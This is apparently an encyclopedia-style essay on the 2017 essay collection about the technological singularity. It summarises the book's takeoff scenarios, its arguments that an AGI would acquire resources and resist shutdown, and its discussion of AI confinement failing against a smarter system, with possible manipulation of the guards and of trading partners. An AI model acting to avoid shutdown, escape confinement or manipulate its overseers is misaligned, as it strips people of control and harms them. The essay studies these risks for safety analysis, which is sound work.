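# The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey (2017), edited by Callaghan, Miller, Yampolskiy and Armstrong

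## The book, its contributors and its reception

*The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey* is a collection of essays about what advanced artificial intelligence could do to human society and what people could do about it in advance. Victor Callaghan, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Armstrong edited the 261-page book. Springer published it in May 2017 in the Frontiers Collection, a series for non-specialists on open problems in science. The cybernetics researcher Kevin Warwick wrote the foreword. Armstrong's introduction opens the book, and the other thirteen chapters fall into three parts: risks and responses, managing the "journey", and closing reflections. An appendix reprints the 1993 essay in which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity".

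Broadly, a technological singularity is a point after which advanced AI makes the future hard to predict or control. Most of the contributors' accounts of it rely on three other ideas. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across many domains, including ones new to it. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. Recursive self-improvement, which might lead from AGI to superintelligence, is a process in which an AI redesigns itself, then uses its improved abilities to redesign itself again. The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument for this process its classic form in the 1960s, in a passage that Thorstad (2024) quotes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design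 better machines than humans can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

### A sequel with a different aim

The book follows Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses*, which is dated 2012 but reached shops in April 2013. The earlier book's editors were a computer scientist, Amnon Eden of the University of Essex, and three philosophers. They began by asking whether the subject deserved serious attention. In their call for essays, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, Eden, Søraker and Moor asked whether an intelligence explosion was a genuine threat to human existence or whether Alan Turing and others had deluded themselves. They complained that most of what people heard about it came from fiction and "apocalyptic propaganda". In *About the Volume*, Eden, Moor and colleagues stated their goal more soberly, saying they wanted contributors to turn the singularity hypothesis into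 a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture".

Work on the sequel was under way within weeks. On 18 May 2013 Eden, Callaghan and Miller, in *Call for Contributions, The Technological Singularity*, invited essays for a second volume with the working title "A Pragmatic Perspective". They referred authors to the website of the Creative Science Foundation, which Callaghan directs. This time they hoped for economic, business, historical, political and psychological theories as well as science and engineering, and they asked authors to apply those theories to the hypotheses in the earlier book. This changed the task, because an author who applies economics to an intelligence explosion must first suppose that one might happen.

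Eden and his co-editors planned to publish the book in the last quarter of 2014, but it came out two and a half years later, with a new subtitle. Eden was no longer listed as an editor, and Yampolskiy and Armstrong had been added. The delay mattered somewhat because the field was changing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, covered many of the same topics and reached a far larger audience.

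The two books also differ in how they handle disagreement. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, 17 of the 20 chapters have at least one printed reply, for 21 replies in all. When the physicist Theodore Modis argued that the singularity cannot happen, Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, two of the best-known believers, replied right after his chapter. The economist Robin Hanson replied to two chapters by people more worried about AI than he was. The editors also devoted one of the book's four parts, six chapters long, to scepticism.

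Callaghan and his co-editors dropped both devices. The 2017 book does include doubts among its chapters, but nobody answers them or is required to. The nearest thing to a commentary is in chapter 3, a long survey of proposals for dealing with AGI, where Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy close nearly every group of proposals with a passage titled "Our View". These passages are useful, though they leave Sotala and Yampolskiy with the last word.

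The printed replies in the 2012 book at least let readers see where two people disagreed, though they didn't guarantee a good argument. David Wood, who chairs the London Futurists, a discussion group, praised that book on the *Singularity Hypotheses* blog but found its writers often "speaking right past each other". Readers of the sequel have to work out the disagreements themselves, and its chapters come from fields whose members seldom read one another.

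### Editors and contributors

Callaghan is a computer scientist at Essex who works on robotics and "intelligent environments", meaning rooms and buildings with computers built into them. Miller is an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts who also has a law degree and wrote *Singularity Rising*. Yampolskiy runs a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville and writes on AI safety. Armstrong was then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where his subjects included formal decision theory and how an AI might learn humane values. All four had an interest in taking the singularity seriously, and three of them wrote chapters.

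| Chapter | Authors | Field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Introduction to the Technological Singularity | Stuart Armstrong | Decision theory, AI risk |
| 2. Risks of the Journey to the Singularity | Kaj Sotala, Roman Yampolskiy | AI risk, computer science |
| 3. Responses to the Journey to the Singularity | Kaj Sotala, Roman Yampolskiy | AI risk, computer science |
| 4. How Change Agencies Can Affect Our Path Towards a Singularity | Ping Zheng, Mohammed-Asif Akhmad | Business |
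| 5. Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests | Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein | Mathematics, computer science |
| 6. Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process | Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum | Risk analysis |
| 7. Diminishing Returns and Recursive Self Improving Artificial Intelligence | Andrew Majot, Roman Yampolskiy | Computer science |
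| 8. Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity | Kent Peacock | Philosophy of science |
| 9. Computer Simulations as a Technological Singularity in the Empirical Sciences | Juan Durán | Philosophy of science |
| 10. Can the Singularity Be Patented? | David Koepsell | Law, philosophy |
| 11. The Emotional Nature of Post-Cognitive Singularities | Jordi Vallverdú | Philosophy |
| 12. A Psychoanalytic Approach to the Singularity | Graham Clarke | Psychoanalysis |
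| 13. Reflections on the Singularity Journey | James Miller | Economics |
| 14. Singularity Blog Insights | James Miller, with four bloggers | Various |

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of responses to AI contains most of the book's discussion of what to do about it. The survey takes up about sixty pages, close to a quarter of the book, while most other chapters run between ten and twenty-five pages.

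The range of fields is close to what the editors had asked for in 2013. In *How change agencies can affect our path towards a singularity* (2017), Zheng and Akhmad take a social and economic view of technological research and argue that the interplay of the main "change agencies" will decide whether the world heads for a singularity or for an "anti-singularity event". Soares and Fallenstein write about unsolved problems in logic and decision theory. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded.

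Much of the material had appeared before. Sotala and Yampolskiy reworked a survey they had published in the journal *Physica Scripta*, and MIRI had circulated Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda as a technical report in 2014. For chapter 14, Callaghan and colleagues list posts by four bloggers: Yudkowsky, Armstrong, Scott Siskind (a psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander) and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Several contributors had also been involved in *Singularity Hypotheses*. Miller and Yampolskiy had written chapters for it, Yudkowsky a chapter and a reply, and Vallverdú and Vinge replies. Koepsell had endorsed it. The sequel brought in new disciplines, but its core came from a fairly small circle of people who already knew each other's work.

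### What "singularity" means

Armstrong (2017) begins *Introduction to the Technological Singularity* by acknowledging that people use the word "singularity" in varying and ambiguous ways. He cites a 2010 overview by Anders Sandberg, a colleague at Oxford, who had counted nine definitions, including accelerating change, the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, a phase transition in society and literally infinite progress. Several of these could occur without the others.

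Yudkowsky's contribution to chapter 14, "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007), groups uses of the term "singularity" into three broader schools. The grouping is useful because each school supports a different kind of claim.

People in the *accelerating change* school hold that each advance in technology helps produce the next, so technology improves along smooth, usually exponential curves. If they are right, forecasters can extend the curves to predict when future inventions, including AGI, will arrive. Kurzweil is the school's main figure. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his definition of the Singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast and so deeply that human life will never be the same. The definition does not mention a machine smarter than humans.

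The *event horizon* is Vinge's idea that humans can't foresee what will happen once much smarter minds exist, because predicting what such a mind would do requires being about as smart as it is. Someone who accepts this can say that the arrival of such minds matters enormously, but has very little basis for either optimistic or pessimistic forecasts of what comes after.

The *intelligence explosion* is Good's argument and the one Yudkowsky prefers. Its defenders claim that once machines can improve the intelligence that designs them, progress feeds back on itself and accelerates uncontrollably. They do not have to say when that will start.

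Yudkowsky complained that people blend the three. Their strong versions contradict each other, though mild versions are compatible. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099. That forecaster assumes that superhuman minds will not change the pace of progress (which contradicts the intelligence explosion) and that humans can foresee what those minds will do (which contradicts the event horizon).

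Different evidence would also weaken each school's case. A stall in chip manufacturing would badly weaken the case for accelerating change, but would do much less damage to the case for an intelligence explosion, since an AI could in principle improve its own software on existing hardware. Diminishing returns, where each further unit of research effort yields a smaller improvement than the last, would directly weaken the case for an intelligence explosion. They would leave the event horizon argument largely intact, because a superior mind would be hard to predict even if it arrived slowly.

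Later writers have tried to define the term more precisely. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, proposed that careful accounts share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Thorstad, borrowing from the 2012 book, asks which quantity is supposed to grow in any singularity hypothesis, how its growth accelerates, and what break in history results.

His middle question matters a great deal. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold in twenty years, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. That is fast, but it leaves governments time to hold several elections. Thorstad also describes a model of Bostrom's in which growth is hyperbolic, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. In that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at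 18. Loose talk of "exponential" progress hides the difference between these two kinds of growth, and most proposals for managing the journey depend on which kind one has in mind.

The term "singularity" is also ambiguous about who becomes superintelligent. In their overview of *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) described the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation. They identified two routes to it, one in which software minds overtake people and another in which people become more than human by enhancing themselves or copying their brains into computers. The 2012 book has a whole part on this second, posthuman route. The 2017 book mostly treats human enhancement differently, and Sotala and Yampolskiy list it among the possible responses to dangerous AI. Durán also applies the word "singularity" to computer simulations that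 might displace human scientists from the centre of knowledge production.

Armstrong's own position is closest to the event horizon view. Experts have a poor record of predicting AI, and he thinks there are sound theoretical reasons for that as well as empirical ones. He cites, among other sources, Philip Tetlock's work on how badly political experts forecast. He still argues that an AI comparable to humans could become extremely powerful by one of several plausible routes, some of which do not require superintelligence, and that the chance of danger to humanity as a whole is too large to ignore. He thinks uncertainty does not justify doing nothing, because declaring AI safe is itself a very confident prediction.

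The argument is sound, but it refutes only the claim that AI is certainly safe, which few careful sceptics make. Readers need the later chapters to judge how large the danger is and how much anyone should spend on it.

### Reception

The book seems to have drawn few signed reviews. G. R. Mayforth reviewed it in May 2018 for *Computing Reviews*, which publishes short reviews of work in computing. Mayforth found "a wealth of information", hundreds of references to recent research and well-written papers, and thought that the editors had done "a fine job of collecting and presenting all sides of the AGI issue". Booksellers reproduce the review with a cut in the middle, so their version may omit criticism. "All sides" is generous, since the book has no sceptics' section, though its predecessor had one.

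Other praise in and around the book deserves less weight. Springer advertises "informed yet jargon-free contributions", but Soares and Fallenstein's chapter on logic and decision theory hardly fits that description. Warwick was not a neutral choice for the foreword. Warwick (2004) had already warned in *March of the Machines* that intelligent machines threaten humanity, and its publisher promoted the book for its "dystopian warnings".

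*Singularity Hypotheses* received more attention than its sequel. Its editors collected comments on their blog from more than a dozen people, including the computer scientists Terry Winograd and Murray Shanahan. Many were short, friendly back-cover comments, but Nazaretyan (2014) reviewed the book over four pages in *Minds and Machines*, and Harold Linstone, who edited *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, drafted a review that praised the sceptical part as the most provocative. In one back-cover comment, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey regretted that nobody had asked whether the kind of recursive self-improvement a singularity needs might be provably impossible. In the sequel, Majot and Yampolskiy's chapter on diminishing returns takes up the related but separate question of whether such self-improvement would slow down.

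Scholars who write about the singularity know the 2017 book but may not use it much. Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, cites it once in his introduction, next to the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*, as one of "several volumes of essays" on the subject. When he then defines the hypothesis, he takes his framework from the 2012 book's overview and cites further chapters of that book by Modis and by Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, but he cites no chapter of the 2017 sequel there. One philosopher's citations are weak evidence, and citations probably understate the reach of the most useful chapters, since earlier versions of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey and MIRI's research agenda were available elsewhere. The contributors kept publishing on the subject. Baum and Yampolskiy, for example, both have essays in Logan's 2020 collection, *AI and the Singularity*.

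## The singularity scenarios in the book

### Vinge's forecast

Vinge wrote the essay in the book's appendix for a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. By then he had been writing about the singularity for a decade. His list of his non-fiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, begins with a 1983 column in *Omni* magazine that he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

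*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes four ways technology might produce an intelligence greater than a human's. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge was more confident that one of these would happen because there were several routes and only one had to succeed. But he also said that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so they are not really independent.

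Vinge expected a sharp break because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can imagine the results of their actions, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

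Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the name "intelligence amplification" and thought they might well produce superhuman intelligence before AI did, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and treating the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. He had hoped this approach would be clearly safer than AI, but by the end of the essay he doubted it. Amplifying individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and humans carry a long evolutionary history of deadly competition that a mind designed from scratch might lack.

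Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, which meant by early 2023, and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty-year deadline passed without such an intelligence, but the wider forecast is still open, with four years left as of December 2026. AI systems now outdo leading experts on some very hard intellectual problems, especially in mathematics, but no publicly known system is better than the best people in practically every field. Good's forecast, which Vinge quotes, was that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, and it has clearly failed.

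Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong about the singularity. Single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers believed, which could make the computers of the early 1990s up to ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. In that case, he expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s because engineers would not be able to automate the design of such complex machines. But performance kept growing, and the world's five-hundredth fastest supercomputer was more than three times as fast in June 2016 as in November 2012. The sign Vinge gave for being wrong had therefore not appeared, though this doesn't prove that a singularity is coming.

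### Two paths to catastrophe

Vinge said little about how the runaway would unfold, except that it would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who set it off. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) gave much more detail in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, and they reworked the opening of that survey into chapter 2 of the book. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. They describe both a gradual and a sudden path to such a catastrophe.

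On the gradual path, nothing dramatic happens for a long time. Employers replace workers with machines when the machines cost less, work longer or make fewer errors. Today's narrow AI often needs major changes or a complete redesign for each new task, which limits how much work employers can automate. The remaining work requires flexibility, and it makes up a growing share of the economy as everything else is automated. This strengthens the incentive to build AGI, which could learn new jobs without a redesign. Once AGI exists, people leave more and more decisions to it, until replacing it becomes very hard.

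An AGI would not need formal authority for this. It might run a company as its chief executive or carry out the countless small tasks the company needs every day. In both cases, the people nominally in charge would rely on it.

This gradual path is easy to believe in because each step is an ordinary business decision. Dependence on AGIs isn't a catastrophe in itself; people already depend on electricity grids without fearing them. The path ends in disaster only if the AGIs also act on goals that conflict with human ones and people fail to notice or correct this in the years they have.

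Sotala and Yampolskiy borrow three scenarios from the AI researchers Stephan Bugaj and Ben Goertzel. In the capped intelligence scenario, something keeps every AGI at roughly the human level. In a soft takeoff, AGIs become far more powerful than humans, but slowly enough for people to stay involved. In a hard takeoff, an AGI gains effective control of the world too fast for society to react. Bugaj and Goertzel reserved "hard takeoff" for a period of months or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy extend it to a few years, because even that might be too short for society to react. Their definition makes a hard takeoff more plausible, but it also includes cases where a well-prepared government could act.

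### How a hard takeoff might happen

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe three mechanisms, which could also occur together and feed into each other.

A *hardware overhang* is a state in which far more computing power exists than AGI needs. It would arise if engineers kept building faster computers while nobody knew how to write AGI software. Whoever then wrote it could copy it onto every suitable machine, so the world might go quickly from one AGI to thousands or millions.

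The size of any overhang depends on how much computing power a mind needs. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that the human brain can perform 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Bostrom's estimate of around 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in November 2012 could perform about 10¹⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts) per second, which is the capacity of 100 brains by Moravec's estimate and a tenth of a brain by Bostrom's. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, so if hardware doubled in speed every two years, the dates they imply for a given type of machine to match a brain would be twenty years apart.

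This calculation is uncertain for two reasons. The brain estimates count operations, while the supercomputer rankings count floating-point operations, and Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that there is no reliable way to convert one into the other. The calculation also assumes that an AGI would need about as much computing power as a brain, but it might need much more or much less. An overhang is a real possibility, but these numbers are not enough to tell whether one existed in 2012.

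The effect of an overhang would also depend on how the software improved. AGIs would take over jobs gradually if programmers made the software 1% better at a time, but far more abruptly if a single upgrade took it from the level of a chimpanzee to roughly that of a human. An AGI could rent extra computing power from companies such as Amazon and Google if it had money, or might break into other people's machines if it didn't. Sotala and Yampolskiy point to the Slammer worm, malicious software that infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. But Slammer was tiny, and AGI software would presumably be enormous and need much better machines, so we can infer little from the worm's speed about how fast an AGI could spread.

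In a *speed explosion*, intelligent machines design faster machines, move onto them, and then design the next generation sooner. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument in 1985. If human-level AIs need two years to produce a computer twice as fast as the one they run on, they will think twice as fast on the new computer, so the next doubling will take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so by this arithmetic speed would become infinite after four years. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that physical limits would end the process before then, but by that time machines might be doing most tasks far faster than people.

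The series adds up to 4 only if every part of the work gets faster. If six months of each cycle go into something that quicker thinking cannot shorten, such as building a factory, only the other eighteen months halve each time. The intervals are then 2 years, 1¼ years, ⅞ of a year and so on, and they never drop below six months.

| Doublings of speed | Years elapsed if all the work accelerates | Years elapsed if six months per cycle cannot |
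| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 13.0 |

With the fixed step, the total time grows without limit, so speed never becomes infinite. Speed would still grow exponentially, eventually doubling every six months, four times as often as at the start.

Sotala and Yampolskiy recognise a version of this problem. They write that an AGI's need for human help in producing hardware would limit the pace, so a rapid speed explosion requires machines to do much of the manufacturing. They think machines might already be doing this when AGI arrives. They also cite Loosemore and Goertzel's suggestion that a lack of capable researchers holds companies back more than the difficulty of experiments does. That may be true today, but it's weak evidence about a speed explosion, because experiments and construction would become the bottleneck if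 AIs made good researchers plentiful.

In an *intelligence explosion*, machines come to think better as well as faster. Vinge similarly distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running at high speed, from "strong" superhumanity, which also thinks better. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak version, and that the strong version would be much stranger.

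Sotala and Yampolskiy take their main argument for an intelligence explosion from Yudkowsky. Natural selection made humans more intelligent, but the core process of selection hardly changed. Humans have since learned a great deal but have been unable to make deep changes to the mental processes that produce their intelligence. A mind that could edit itself could improve the process that was improving it. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that powerful improvements of this kind must exist to be found. The argument depends mostly on this condition, which arguments for diminishing returns largely dispute.

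They also report two views that place the process in a wider economy. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued that an AGI would gain little by working on itself alone and, like a person or a company, would do better to specialise and trade. But a community of AGIs trading with one another could still improve rapidly and leave humans behind. Hanson suggested that AGI might lead the economy to double in months instead of years, but he saw this mainly as an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution and doubted that it posed a major risk.

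A soft takeoff could also turn into a hard one. Sotala and Yampolskiy imagine a hardware breakthrough after ten calm years of AGI have created a false sense of security. They make a similar point about research that humans and AIs do together. If the AIs' part takes almost no time, the speed depends on the humans' part. Cutting the human share from 100% to 50% then doubles the speed at most, which might not alarm anyone, but cutting it from 50% to 1% speeds research up by another factor of fifty. (Sotala and Yampolskiy say ninety-nine times faster, but that is the gain over research done entirely by humans.) Modest gains from automating half of a research process are therefore a poor guide to the gains from automating nearly all of it.

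A soft takeoff might also be unsafe, because it would allow many competing AGIs to develop, and those least constrained by goals such as respecting human values might win. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore want precautions that work for both hard and soft takeoffs.

### Power without superintelligence

One route to power that Armstrong describes is a "supercommittee" of human-level AIs. Much of the argument about takeoffs concerns whether machines could become vastly smarter than people, but this route does not depend on that. Engineers who had built one such AI could copy it, train the copies in different skills and network them. No member would need to surpass the best human in its field. The group might still combine the abilities of a great scientist, a great investor and a great political strategist, and its members could exchange information far faster than people in a meeting.

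One objection to the supercommittee scenario is that governments and large companies are already networks of human-level minds, and none of them has taken over the world. A supercommittee would need some further advantage, and the likely ones are easy copying, high speed and members who all want the same thing. The first two depend on hardware. By Moravec's estimate, the fastest computer of 2012 could have run a committee of a hundred, but by Bostrom's it could not have run one member at full speed.

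Still, the supercommittee avoids one common doubt about superintelligence. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen argued that a stand-alone computer is very unlikely to become superintelligent, because the distributed intelligence of a society always outmatches that of an individual. The supercommittee, as a large group of cooperating AIs, would have distributed intelligence too.

Armstrong also argues that a harmless goal can become dangerous in a powerful system, and he gives the example of a spam filter. An ordinary filter can keep unwanted messages out of an inbox only by sorting the messages that arrive. A vastly more powerful system with the same goal could shut down the networks that carry email, or get rid of the people who send it. The ordinary filter is safe because it can do so little, and years of good behaviour by weak systems would not reveal the problem.

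The example is deliberately absurd, and nobody would knowingly build a spam filter that could do this. Armstrong's argument requires only that designers usually leave out most of what they care about when they state a goal, and that these omissions matter more as the system becomes more powerful.

### Whether AIs would have a motive to harm people

Several writers reply that machines would not have such ambitions. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Blay Whitby, a philosopher of AI, thought AGIs would have no particular motivation to act against humans. Whitby also observed that the most intelligent people have not consistently gained the most authority in history, and he expected computers to augment people rather than replace them. Jenkins partly agreed, arguing that a machine would act against humans only if someone had programmed it to value itself above them, but she still considered AGI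 a real concern.

Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that a system can do harm without being hostile, as automated trading programs did when they contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" of the American stock market. For AGIs, they rely on an argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and by Bostrom. Whatever a system's goal is, extra resources will usually help it, and the system is more likely to achieve the goal if it continues to exist. An AGI that reasons well about its goal therefore has reason to acquire resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. This argument answers Jenkins directly because it does not require the AGI to have a survival instinct or any special regard for itself.

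This defeats the claim that machines without malice must be safe, but it is less convincing as a prediction. It applies to AGIs that pursue their goals consistently and efficiently, and Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves tie it to systems that "follow rational economic theory". Real systems might be less single-minded. Even a very efficient AGI might do better to buy what it needs and obey the law, as long as humans could punish it for stealing. Whether it would disregard people's safety depends partly on how much more powerful than them it had become. The argument about motives therefore relies on the arguments about power, and anyone who doubts that a takeoff will be hard has some reason to worry less about motives too.

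Sotala and Yampolskiy think that giving AGIs good goals from the start is much harder than it sounds, because no existing moral theory captures everything that people value. A machine told to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to provide. Although human values have always varied between cultures and generations, Yudkowsky thinks it would not be enough to get most of them right. He gives the example of an AGI that respects everything people value except novelty, which might fill a solar system with minds that repeat one excellent experience forever. Even if one AGI were safe, people would also have to make nearly all the others safe or stop them from doing serious harm.

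### Chapters that use the word differently

Three of the later chapters have little to do with any of these scenarios.

Durán asks what it would take for computer simulations to be a technological singularity in the empirical sciences. By his definition, computers must both enhance human cognitive abilities and displace humans from the centre of the production of knowledge. He considers the enhancement relatively unproblematic. To establish the displacement, he argues that simulations can be reliable, meaning that they give valid results most of the time. A reliable simulation has to represent its target accurately and compute without errors. Durán tries to ground both requirements in verification and validation, the methods scientists use to check that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results fit the world. He tries to keep human agents out of this account, because humans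 would not be displaced if they still had to vouch for a simulation's reliability.

This resembles Vinge's analogy with evolution, which was also about running simulations faster than human brains can. But Durán's singularity doesn't require superintelligence, self-improvement or a machine with goals, and it could happen without endangering human survival. It therefore doesn't compete with the AI scenarios. It is a narrower claim about who or what produces scientific knowledge, and can be disputed on its own terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes a decades-old debate over whether simulations are extensions of modelling or closer to experiments. If they are extensions of modelling, the scientists who choose the models and questions seem to keep a nearly central role in producing knowledge, however reliable the computing is.

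Vallverdú's chapter focuses on emotion rather than intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument does not depend on whether machines have feelings, because an AGI could seek resources without wanting them in any emotional sense. A theory of machine emotion might help explain how some AIs would behave, but it would not by itself show how quickly AIs could gain power. Vallverdú's later article in Catalan, *La transferència antropomòrfica de la Intel·ligència Artificial* (2021), connects talk of robots with emotions to a human need to see the world in emotional terms, which leads people to believe that machines feel or that the sky gets angry. People can make this mistake by picturing a resentful machine or by feeling safe because a machine seems friendly.

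Clarke approaches the singularity through psychoanalysis, which shifts the subject from the technology to people's feelings about it. Psychoanalysts study wishes and fears that people do not recognise in themselves, and their methods might help explain why some people long for a singularity and others dread it. But a forecast can appeal to someone's unconscious wishes and still be correct, so explaining forecasters' motives cannot settle how much hardware an AGI needs or whether there would be a hard takeoff.

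## What the contributors propose to do

Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the responses to dangerous AGI into three groups. Society could act, for example through laws. Engineers could constrain an AGI from outside, or they could design it to be safe. In chapter 3 they review dozens of proposals and conclude that many have serious problems or would help only a little.

### Whether to do anything yet

Some writers would do nothing, at least for now. Their best argument, made by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, is that ethical concern is scarce and shouldn't be wasted on unlikely futures. Daniel Dennett similarly called worrying about AGI an "imprudent pastime" that distracts from nearer threats. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that anyone who ignores the risk completely must be confident of at least one of four things: AGI is very remote, it would pose no major risk, no useful work is possible yet, or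 human extinction wouldn't matter. They think AI forecasts have too poor a record for anyone to be confident of the first, and they reject the other three.

They also compare AGI with asteroids. Many models give one civilisation-threatening impact per 500,000 years or more, but some are consistent with one per 100,000 years. At that rate, the chance of an impact in the next century is about 0.1%, and scientists still consider the problem worth studying. AGI would pose an equal risk if there were a 10% chance of someone building it this century and a 1% chance of it then causing a catastrophe, and even someone quite sceptical could accept both numbers.

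This argument shows that a low probability isn't enough reason to ignore a risk, but it doesn't establish how much to spend. Astronomers can estimate impact rates from craters and from counts of nearby objects. Nobody has a comparable record for AGI, so the 10% and the 1% are guesses. Researchers might also work on the wrong problem.

In "No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work" (2015), one of the blog posts in chapter 14, Siskind argues for starting safety research early. He thinks some problems don't depend on the details of an AI's design. One is "wireheading", in which a system that learns from rewards takes control of the reward signal instead of doing what its designers wanted to encourage. Researchers can study this problem before anyone knows how to build AGI, and they may run out of time if they wait for clear signs of danger.

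The main objection is that early work may not apply to the systems people actually build. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on MIRI's research agenda doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and thought safety and capability had to develop together. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, accept that early work may prove irrelevant but consider it much riskier to make no preparations. The objection is weaker against Siskind's example than against work tied to one kind of design, because today's AI systems sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task.

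### Laws, mergers and bans

Hanson proposes to integrate AGIs into society through a legal system that both they and humans want to keep. If AGIs respect property and get what they want through trade, people need to care much less about what AGIs value. Younger people don't band together to seize the wealth of the retired, though they could, and AGIs might similarly let humanity "retire".

The weakness of integration is that AGIs might stop needing the arrangement. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because horses could compete with engines only at a wage too low to cover their feed. AGIs could also respect property rights while talking people into ruinous trades. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that only trustworthy AGIs could enforce the rules on the others, so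 integration requires first solving the problem of how to design trustworthy AGIs.

The most detailed proposal for regulation they found is Grant Wilson's treaty. If a body of experts decided that a line of research gave reasonable cause for concern, states would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it. The best argument for such a treaty is that countries have brought many other technologies under international rules, and that an AGI arms race is one of the worst possible outcomes. But a single country that refused to cooperate could still cause a catastrophe, and nobody has drawn a clear line between AGI and ordinary AI. Goertzel and Joel Pitt suspected that governments would not act before an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. They warned that full AGI might then arrive before diplomats had finished negotiating.

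People might also keep up with AGIs by merging with them. Sotala and Yampolskiy prefer uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. The best argument for it is that an uploaded research team running at high speed could do years of safety work while little time passed outside. The main weakness is that AGI may come first. Yudkowsky compares uploading to enlarging a living bird until it can carry passengers, which is much harder than learning the principles of flight and building a Boeing 747. Competition could also favour uploads that copied themselves freely and didn't mind deletion, so Sotala and Yampolskiy expect uploading to give people more time at most.

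Koepsell's chapter raises a legal problem with merging people and machines. The law already lets companies own synthetic organisms, so if a singularity came about this way, patents might give companies rights over parts of what people had become. Patents usually expire after about twenty years, but that could be a long time during a rapid transition.

Bill McKibben, writing mainly about genetic engineering, suggested stopping AGI research altogether. His best evidence is that China gave up ocean seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, but neither country did so permanently. Western countries could abandon the pesticide DDT because they had alternatives, which probably don't exist for AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy know of no society that permanently gave up a technology with so many uses, and they dismiss this whole class of proposals as unviable. They include in it the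 writer Gwern Branwen's observation that progress in computer chips depends on a few expensive factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret.

Besides governments, the "change agencies" that Zheng and Akhmad study include international companies, entrepreneurs and individuals, who influence a technology by investing in it, adopting it or refusing it. This helps correct proposals that treat "society" as one actor, though it is more a way of analysing change than a plan.

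### Confinement and safe design

AGI confinement means restricting an AI's contact with the outside world. In one version, Yampolskiy would let people ask an AGI only "safe questions", meaning ones that humans could eventually answer without it, such as which of two possible cancer cures to investigate first. The best argument for confinement is that it could be inexpensive. Sotala and Yampolskiy would like ready-made confinement software to exist, because a team that built an AGI unexpectedly might have made no other preparations.

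The weakness of confinement is that an AGI is useless unless someone observes it, and it gains some influence over anyone who does. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect confinement to fail against a mind far more intelligent than its guards. They also worry that a team using a basic confinement protocol might think it had been careful enough.

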